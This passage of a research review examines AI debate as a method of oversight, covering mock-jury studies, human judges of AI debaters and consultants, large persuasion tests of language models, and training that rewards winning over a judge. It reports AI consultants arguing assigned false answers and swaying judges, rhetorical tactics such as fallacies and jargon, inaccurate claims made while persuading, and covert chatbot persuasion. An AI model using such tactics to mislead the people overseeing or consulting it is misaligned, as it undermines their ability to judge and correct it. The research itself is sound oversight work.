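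### Verdicts without a right answer

Diamond and colleagues are also unusual in using real jurors. They note that research on how jurors respond to lawyers has mostly used college students, and Williams and colleagues recruited participants from introductory psychology classes. Students may be reasonable stand-ins for the people researchers hire to judge AI debates, but they are less like the experts who might oversee an AI system in practice.

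A more serious limit is that nobody knows the right verdict in most of these cases. Researchers sometimes compare juries with professional judges instead. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of the field, describes a study of 3,500 real trials in which the trial judge agreed with the jury 78% of the time. The judge and jury can both be wrong when they agree, so this figure doesn't measure how often juries are right.

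Mock trials can therefore measure how far a tactic shifts verdicts, but not whether the shift improves them. The experimenters recorded volunteering bad news as successful in both the assault case and the crash case. The trial judge had told jurors not to treat the assault defendant's record as evidence of guilt, so their verdicts may have improved when he volunteered it and they gave it less weight. The driver's drinking was plainly relevant to the crash, so jurors who played it down may have made a mistake.

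### People who know they have heard one side

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) measured accuracy by asking people to predict how others had voted, which has a right answer. In the main experiment, 137 students read short accounts of six legal disputes. In one dispute, a shop manager had a union representative arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read only one side's arguments, while others read both sides and voted as jurors. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff.

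The students who read one side were told repeatedly that the jurors had seen both. The arguments they didn't see contained no new facts and were fairly easy to predict from the background everyone had read. In a later experiment, 203 students watched films of actors playing lawyers instead of reading the arguments. Each actor spoke for nearly four minutes.

| Form of the arguments | Estimated votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff | After hearing both | After hearing only the defendant |
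|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

In both experiments, people favored whichever side they had heard. The gap was about three votes out of 20 with written arguments and nearly five with filmed ones. It was widest when the two cases were equally persuasive, and small when the jurors had been nearly unanimous.

Students who heard one side were also slightly more confident. The researchers asked each student for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. For the written cases, the range averaged 10.4 votes wide among students who had read one side and 11.1 among those who had read both, although missing information should have made the one-sided group's ranges wider. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments missed the true number by 4.4 votes on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had read both sides. Those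 who had read only the defendant's arguments did no worse than those who had read both. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones.

One-sided evidence does not always help the side that presents it. In experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought the prediction less likely than people given no evidence did (Brown University, 2011). So a consultant with only a weak argument might do better to say nothing.

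In their last experiment, Brenner and colleagues tested a simple remedy. Before making a prediction, half of 149 students had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. This reduced the gap between the predictions of students who had read opposite sides from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, students expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the gap apparently came more from failing to think about that side than from underrating it.

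The same question would be easy to put to someone judging an AI consultant, but it might work less well. The students had all the relevant facts, so they could work out what the other side would say. The astronomy judge didn't have the facts to do this, and might conclude that the case against Mercury is weak.

The arguments in these experiments never referred to the other side, so they contained no preemptive rebuttals. Adding phrases like "You may object that..." might remind people that another side exists, as the researchers' question did. Or, after reading three objections and three answers, people might feel they had already heard from the other side, and the question would lose its effect. An experimenter could test this by rerunning the last experiment with a version in which each side answers a few of the other's weaker points.

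## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

Experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, unlike most mock trials, so researchers can check whether an argument moved people towards the truth. In most of these experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI consultant, but rhetorical tactics still shifted their verdicts. None of the experiments varied the use of preemptive rebuttal, although the published prompts and samples contain a few things similar to it.

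### Short debates and hidden texts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, reviews two early debate experiments that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Human judges answered hard reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text, and debates of one or two turns did not make them more accurate.

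Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with debaters who had read a story that the judge had not. Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in the same kind of setting and found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that human judges in Khan's study answered up to 88% of questions correctly.

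Khan's result is encouraging because it suggests that skill at arguing helps a debater more when that debater is right. But both debaters became more persuasive together, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the debater with the wrong answer has an effective trick.

A later test of short debates again found little effect. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with a language model before choosing between two answers, and half also read the model's arguments for each answer. Those who read the arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by copying it.

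Copying the model's answers fails when the model is wrong, which is the case that matters for oversight. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who does this can score well without catching any of the model's mistakes.

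In their main experiment, 106 freelancers checked a model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong. A judge who searches for the objection that a consultant left out may therefore become more convinced of the consultant's answer.

More recently, researchers dropped the hidden text and asked judges for an answer before the debate began, so they could count how many changed their minds in each direction.

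### Judges who already had an opinion

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The language model GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, and had research papers to cite. Judges could ask questions over three rounds. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

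| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. It beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views but by only 5 points among sceptics, and the 5-point lead could be due to chance.

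The consultancy average combines very different results for honest and dishonest consultants. The published counts imply that judges ended up correct in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer but in only 37% when it defended the wrong one, which means they sided with a dishonest consultant 63% of the time.

Consultants were more persuasive when they were right. Judges who started out wrong switched in 75% of sessions with a consultant who was right, while judges who started out right switched in 51% of sessions with a consultant who was wrong. But talking people out of correct answers about half the time is a poor result for a method of oversight, and these judges had firm views on the general subject.

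Adding an opponent made judges with mainstream views less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

Debate judges also had a better idea of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

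The researchers had two language models look for persuasion strategies in the sessions. Presenting conflicting evidence was the most common strategy for both debaters and consultants. Consultants defending wrong answers did this a little less than those defending right ones (43–48% of claims compared with 52–56%) and appealed to critical thinking a little more. The list of strategies didn't include raising and answering objections, so these figures can't show whether consultants defending wrong answers did that more often.

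All of these human results concern COVID-19. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers climate change, another subject on which people hold strong beliefs.

### Judges new to the subject

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs, so they chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and lab-grown models of embryos. Each of the 507 participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three rounds of up to 100 words per speaker.

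Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose in both groups, but more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's rise from 41.3% may not be due to the debates, because people who start below chance and then guess again tend to improve. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance in a group of this size, and the 9-point lead over consultancy at the end could also be luck.

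The individual changes are more convincing. If people had just guessed again, those who were right at first would have switched as often as those who were wrong.

| Judges | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate judges were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. Consultancy judges changed their minds more often but showed no visible tendency to move toward the right answer, as one would expect if they simply accepted whichever answer the consultant had to defend. However, Rahman's consultancy judges showed some ability to resist a false answer.

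The researchers also tested whether the benefit extended to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For example, they might read about American policy on supersonic flight and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the second figure was not significantly above chance.

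The debaters with wrong answers had an unusually hard job because the researchers told them to keep their arguments consistent with a sweeping false belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. An opponent can refute that by mentioning Concorde. Debate may work less well against a falsehood that fits most of the known facts, as the case for Mercury does.

The questions were also imperfect. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One supposedly false statement was that the United States invested in supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and then changed its priorities. The government had been funding a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the programme in 1971, so a judge had some reason to choose that statement.

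### The detective debates

Liu and colleagues, whose design the first section described, tested whether rhetoric can win a debate for either side. They used four short detective stories, such as one about a diamond necklace that vanishes during a party, and didn't compare debate with anything else.

The judges read only the debate, which was roughly 600 to 800 words long, and never saw the story. Each side first described the case using facts that suited it, then made its accusation, and finally answered the other side. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, because the researchers applied four tactics to each side and wrote two versions of each combination. The four stories had 68 debates in all.

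The tactics went like this:

- Anchoring: the speaker keeps returning to one early fact and weighs everything else against it.
- Fallacies: the speaker relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a straw man.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- Verbosity: the speaker gives a second reason for the accusation, with its own facts.

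The last of these isn't purely rhetorical. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one may be responding sensibly.

Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six language models before showing it to people. They kept a debate if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the tactic and none changed the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The human results therefore describe tactics that had already swayed at least one model, not the average piece of jargon or padding. This makes the results a weaker guide to how often rhetoric matters, but it is less of a problem if the concern is a system that searches for whatever works.

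The researchers paid 400 people to judge one debate each, with a small bonus for picking the culprit. They excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369. Of these, 72 read a plain debate and 297 read an altered one.

In symbols, the shift towards the side using the tactic is

Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ turns log-odds into a probability, and α and β are, as before, the general preference for Side A and the pull of the tactic. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. The first term is then the chance that a judge picks Side A when A uses the tactic, which is 69.3%. The second is the chance when B uses it, which is 52.0%. Half the difference is 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

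The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each tactic, and there was no evidence that any tactic worked better than another. The experiment supports the claim that such tactics work as a group, but it can't establish that any particular one does.

### Help for either side

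Liu and colleagues do not report separate effects for the correct and wrong sides, which a pooled shift can hide. Their published counts allow rough estimates. Judges picked the culprit 51% of the time in the plain debates, about 60% when the correct side used a tactic, and about 43% when the wrong side did.

These tactics seem to have helped whether or not the debater was honest, by about 9 points for an honest debater and about 8 for a dishonest one, though both estimates are very uncertain.

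Even without any added tactics, judges were right only 51% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. If the evidence in a debate barely separates the two sides, style can more easily decide the verdict.

Only Side B visibly gained from using a tactic, which doesn't fit the equation well. Side A always spoke first, and judges picked it 71% of the time in the plain debates and 67% when it used a tactic. Side B's share rose from 29% to 50% when it used one. The equation assumes that both sides gain equally in log-odds, so its estimate falls between their separate results. The 71% may be too high by chance, since only 72 judges saw plain debates. But it's also possible that rhetoric helps most when a speaker is behind or speaks last.

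### Speaking first

Judges picked the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an advantage of speaking first and say that they balanced the order, but they balanced it only across stories. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the gap could also arise if the stories in which it spoke first were easier.

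The table below gives some idea of which explanation is right. The stories come from a website whose readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty, and the paper reports those votes. The table compares them with the verdicts of the 242 debate judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Readers' votes on the culprit that said "guilty" | Debate judges who picked the culprit |
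|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 82% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 58% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 66% | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 88% | 51% |

Readers of the full stories did not find the second pair harder. They were most certain about the leprechaun's trophy, yet only half of the debate judges got it right. This makes a real order effect more plausible. But there were only four stories, and a clue that is obvious in the full text may not have been clear in the debate.

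If speaking first helps, that should matter to anyone using preemptive rebuttal, because the first speaker has the most to anticipate. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and by swapping the order in which their speeches appeared.

### Who noticed

After giving a verdict, judges said whether they had noticed biased debating. In the altered debates 55% said yes, but so did 49% in the plain debates, which had no added tactic. Only 30% correctly named the side using the tactic, and 11% named the tactic itself.

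Judges who correctly named the side using the tactic had picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Perhaps spotting a tactic helps people resist it. However, judges were asked about this after giving their verdict, so they may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who spotted the tactic were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Distrusting whichever side uses a tactic doesn't help when honest debaters use it as often as dishonest ones.

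People who said they were familiar with the tactic they saw were just as likely to follow it as people who weren't. People who knew detective stories well did somewhat worse than those who didn't (42% against 58%), but with so many comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

The judges' explanations suggest that attending to the right evidence matters more than attending to rhetoric. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But this difference came almost entirely from the necklace story, where the culprit's high heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. There, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the quarterback story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

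### Traces of preemptive rebuttal

Liu and colleagues came close to forbidding preemptive rebuttal. For the accusation speech, they instructed each debater not to answer or "model" the other speaker and not to invent an opponent's claim. A debater could answer objections only in its final speech, after the opponent had made its accusation. The straw-man and anchoring tactics each resemble a dishonest variant of preemptive rebuttal, but in these debates both came as replies. In the sample text for anchoring, the debater concedes that the other side's evidence "deserves consideration" before setting it aside.

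The plan for the necklace debates contains something similar to stealing thunder. The innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. To clear him, the side accusing the real thief was to argue that the hostess had put his coat away in a closet, so he couldn't have used the pockets. It was also to mention the facts behind this argument in its opening description, without yet explaining them. The other side was to accuse the colonel mainly because he had been near the bedroom, and to use the pockets as evidence only in the verbose versions.

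If the debates followed this plan, the correct side was the first to tell judges about the pockets. Liu and colleagues report that many judges then took them as the colonel's opportunity to hide the necklace. Of 13 people who decided this story on opportunity, only 2 were right. A fact that a debater introduces early and answers only at the end may hurt the debater's case in between. But nobody compared this with a debate that never mentioned the pockets, so the judges might have suspected the colonel anyway.

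Carro and colleagues publish the first round of a debate about supersonic flight, which contains clearer examples of preemptive rebuttal. The debaters write simultaneously, but each knows which statement the other must defend and uses part of the opening to attack it. The debater with the correct answer points out that Concorde was carrying passengers, which contradicts the idea that such flight was not viable. The debater with the wrong answer tries to dismiss the American ban on supersonic passenger flights by writing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

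This sentence preemptively rebuts the main objection, but it relies on a false claim. It does little harm in the debate, because the judge has just read about Concorde and the date of the ban in the other speech. In a consultancy, the sentence would go unanswered, and a judge who didn't know about Concorde might find it clever and not think to ask whether any supersonic airliner had existed. This is a guess about readers, since the paper gives no verdicts for this debate.

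### More than one judge

Carro and colleagues tested whether groups are harder to sway than individuals by forming 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the experiment.

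In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

Voting was less effective at correcting mistakes that the group shared. When most members started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 42% of the time after the debate. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 44%.

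A rhetorical tactic that appeals to everyone creates exactly this kind of shared mistake. Suppose a judge is evenly split between two sides, and a tactic raises the chance of picking one of them from 50% to 58.6%, as in Liu's experiment. If three such judges decide independently, the chance that at least two pick that side is

3p² − 2p³

where p is the chance for one judge. For p = 0.586 this comes to 63%. The shift grows from 8.6 points to about 13, because the vote amplifies whatever the judges have in common. If the tactic favours the truth that is welcome, but it is equally true of a tactic that favours the wrong side.

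Weighting by confidence has a similar weakness. It helped in Carro's experiment because confident people were more often right. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate, 74% were correct. In Liu's experiment, Carro's weighting would have given extra votes to the most confident judges, who were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to follow the side using the tactic.

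### Why debate can help when rhetoric still works

Debate made people more accurate in the experiments of Carro and Rahman, yet Liu's judges followed rhetoric regardless of which side was right. These two main findings can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Carro and Rahman compare what people believe before and after a debate, while Liu compares one debate with another that contains the same basic case and a tactic on one side. A debate can give judges useful facts and still leave them open to influence from how a speaker presents those facts.

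We can see how the two effects might combine by adding Liu's estimate to the accuracies from other experiments. This assumes that a tactic adds the same 0.366 to the log-odds in every experiment, which nobody has tested.

| Accuracy after ordinary debate | If only the correct side uses the tactic | If only the wrong side uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 57.6% (Carro and colleagues) | 66% | 49% |
| 70.1% (Rahman and colleagues) | 77% | 62% |
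| 88% (Khan and colleagues, at best) | 91% | 84% |

If only dishonest debaters use preemptive rebuttal, Carro's judges do no better than chance, and Rahman's become slightly less accurate than they were before reading anything. Khan's judges, who can check quotes, lose only about 4 points of accuracy because the evidence already strongly favors one answer. Rhetoric is most likely to mislead judges on questions that the debate leaves nearly undecided.

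Another reason the calculation may overstate the danger is that Liu's debaters replied to a fixed summary of the opposing case, not to the other side's actual words, so they couldn't tell the judge when an opponent had used a fallacy or hidden one weak point behind another. Since so few judges noticed these tactics unaided, a reply that pointed them out could make a considerable difference.

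## Persuasion tests of AI systems on the public

Tests of how well AI systems change public opinion have had tens of thousands of participants, compared with a few hundred judges in each experiment on AI debate. The persuasion tests measure how well a single system persuades people when no opponent replies. In written conversation, the best models now persuade people more than expert humans do, apparently because they produce factual claims much faster. None of these tests isolated the effect of preemptive rebuttal, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

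### How the tests work

In a typical test, people state an opinion, talk to an AI system that tries to change it, and then state their opinion again. Researchers randomly assign people to this conversation or to a comparison, such as a chat on a neutral topic or a conversation with a human persuader. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average opinions at the end.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them. An effect of 10 points means average agreement ended 10 points higher than in a group that had no such conversation.

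Like a consultant, the model has to defend an assigned answer. But most political questions have no answer key, so a 10-point shift in opinion could be an improvement or a mistake. Participants also only report an opinion, whereas a judge has to pick an answer and is often paid for picking the right one.

Judges also usually know that a speaker is arguing for an assigned side, which probably makes them harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The experiment covered only policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning before the conversation gave some protection.

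### Facts as the main lever

In the 2025 experiments, each model received one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out the person's views before arguing both did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Lin and colleagues, that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

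Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the direction of the relationship is much clearer than its strength.

Models' claims were less accurate when they were told to supply information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training shifted opinion by 15.9 points, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

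The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly makes more mistakes. This is only slightly reassuring for someone judging the argument, because the false claims apparently didn't make it less persuasive either.

### AI against expert persuaders

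*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several groups of people. The strongest group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system.

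| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results.

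Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed closed the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

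Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasion. The average number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants also seemed unable to tell which persuaders were unreliable. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

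When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The drop matters less for judges, who usually decide straight away.

### Open and covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds without telling them it was trying to. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of this second group then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

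Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these are shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

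This is reassuring about elections but not about oversight, because a judge's job requires sitting through the argument. The open conversation is therefore the better guide to what might happen with judges.

### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

In the persuasion test closest to consultancy, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. A fifth worked alone. The rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew only that their partner's input might or might not be helpful.

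| Persuader | Picked the persuader's answer when it was right | Picked it when it was wrong | Average pull towards the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 17 points |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% | 10 points |

The last column is calculated the same way as the 8.6-point shift for rhetorical tactics in the detective debates. The figures here should be larger because each covers a whole argument rather than one tactic. The same calculation gives more than 20 points for Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 consultancies.

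Right answers were clearly easier to argue for, since most people resisted the wrong ones. But Claude's advantage over human persuaders was 10 points for wrong answers and only 3 for right ones, perhaps because people were already accepting most of the right ones. Overall, people were therefore right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human. These totals are approximate because about a third of the questions asked for forecasts.

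People also followed Claude less as the quiz went on, but they did not follow human persuaders less. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that people were learning that Claude was unreliable. A judge overseeing an AI system on questions nobody can check would have fewer chances to learn this.

The researchers thought Claude might have persuaded people by sounding more certain. The 2026 experiments with debaters do not support this as a general explanation. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead.

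### Why an earlier review found no difference

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were only 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is compatible with the large effects in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, because those compared AI persuasion with no persuasion at all.

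The review's result is harder to reconcile with AI systems' later victories over debaters and canvassers. Part of the explanation is that the review searched for studies only up to May 2025. Seven of its twelve comparisons also used a single written message, always from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A person writing one message can take as long as necessary, so an AI system gains no advantage from its speed. Speed is a large advantage in a live conversation, and the AI that had to write at human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters.

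Model quality probably also affects persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven recent models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The meta-analysis offers only weak support for these explanations. The type of model, the format and the topic together accounted for 82% of the variation between its results, but none was statistically significant alone. With only twelve results, several categories combined can fit well by chance.

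Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

### Looking for preemptive rebuttal

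None of the eight instructions in the 2025 experiments told a model to anticipate objections. One drew on a mixture of techniques from debates in the UK Parliament, which may have included rebuttal, but the experiment cannot separate rebuttal's effect from that of the other techniques.

Another part of those experiments inadvertently came close to testing preemptive rebuttal. Before the conversation, participants wrote down why they held their view, and some of the models received this explanation, so they could answer a person's reasons before the person raised them. Pooled across all methods, tailoring added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than a point. But nobody told the models to use the reasons this way, and participants whose models hadn't seen their reasons could still raise them during the conversation.

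Models might also use preemptive rebuttal without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models about marketing, mental health, politics and general knowledge. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply. When models had no instruction to persuade, 69% of their replies contained a logical appeal and 34% framed the subject in a particular light. Human comments on the same topics used logical appeals only 23% of the time.

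The techniques that Poungpeth and colleagues report do not include anticipating an objection. A passage that did so would probably count as a logical appeal. The labelling model could also assign at most three techniques to each reply, and only 58% of its labels were correct in a check against human experts, so the audit could easily miss a technique that appears in one sentence of a long answer.

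One of its results is relevant to a judge who has to think of a missing objection. Models invited the user to reflect in about a fifth of their replies when they weren't instructed to persuade, but in 4% when they were.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, coded 1,532 AI-written comments that University of Zurich researchers had covertly posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some concession or agreement appeared in 73% of the comments and some disagreement or correction in 93%, so at least 65% contained both. Conceding a point and then arguing against it resembles preemptive rebuttal, but these comments answered views that someone had already posted. The coding also doesn't measure whether these moves changed anyone's mind.

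The only direct measure comes from Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*. Their software scores a text on 15 features, including acknowledging and refuting the opponent's view. They applied it to four collections of arguments with some record of how persuasive each argument was. The AI company Anthropic assembled one of these collections to measure the persuasiveness of language models.

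Gong and colleagues mainly single out evidence, logical connections and emotional language as predictors of persuasion, rather than refutation. This is weak evidence against preemptive rebuttal, because their software relies on word lists and simple rules and can't distinguish a strong answer from a bare dismissal. On the Anthropic collection, it also predicted persuasion correctly only 53% of the time. Only about a third of the arguments there counted as persuasive, so calling every argument unpersuasive would have been more accurate.

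### Answered objections or more information

The persuasion tests suggest that long, thorough arguments persuade people because they contain a lot of information. This explanation is simpler than the idea that such arguments work by seeming to leave no objection standing. Hackenburg and colleagues describe three ways the amount of information could have this effect, though the data from their 2026 experiments cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include one that convinces a particular person, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

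Their data also cannot separate information from rebuttal, because answers to objections contain many facts. In the Mercury example, a fact-checker would count the cold nights, the 400 °C day side and the reflective clouds of Venus as claims, though all three appear in answers to objections. Limiting the AI to about 50 words per reply also left it less room for both information and rebuttal.

The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who agreed relatively little with the statement at the start, and 3.7 among those who agreed more. We would expect this if answering objections mattered, since opponents have more of them, but people who already agree also have less room to move. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). This fits the information account better, because people who know a subject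 well should have more objections for the AI to answer.

The information account is better supported, mostly because researchers have deliberately varied how much information models supply and have never done the same for rebuttals. However, the number of claims can't fully explain the results. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI system that made about twelve. Perhaps the debaters chose better points or responded more closely to what the other person had written.

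A third possibility is that people don't argue back enough. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI system argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, so arguing with it may have seemed pointless.

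If people raise fewer objections when they know they are talking to an AI system, that can't explain the AI's victory over the debaters, because those participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. Its long, rapid replies may still have left them less opportunity to argue. But raising fewer objections could make preemptive rebuttal more effective, because a larger share of the objections people consider would be ones the system chose. Judges told to question a consultant may push back harder than people chatting about when to exercise.

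## Training experiments in which models learn to win over a judge

In the persuasion tests, researchers usually told a model to persuade. Training can produce persuasive habits without that instruction, because the model learns to give more of the kinds of answers that a judge scores highly. If answers with preemptive rebuttals score slightly better, the model will tend to write more of them, even if nobody intended this.

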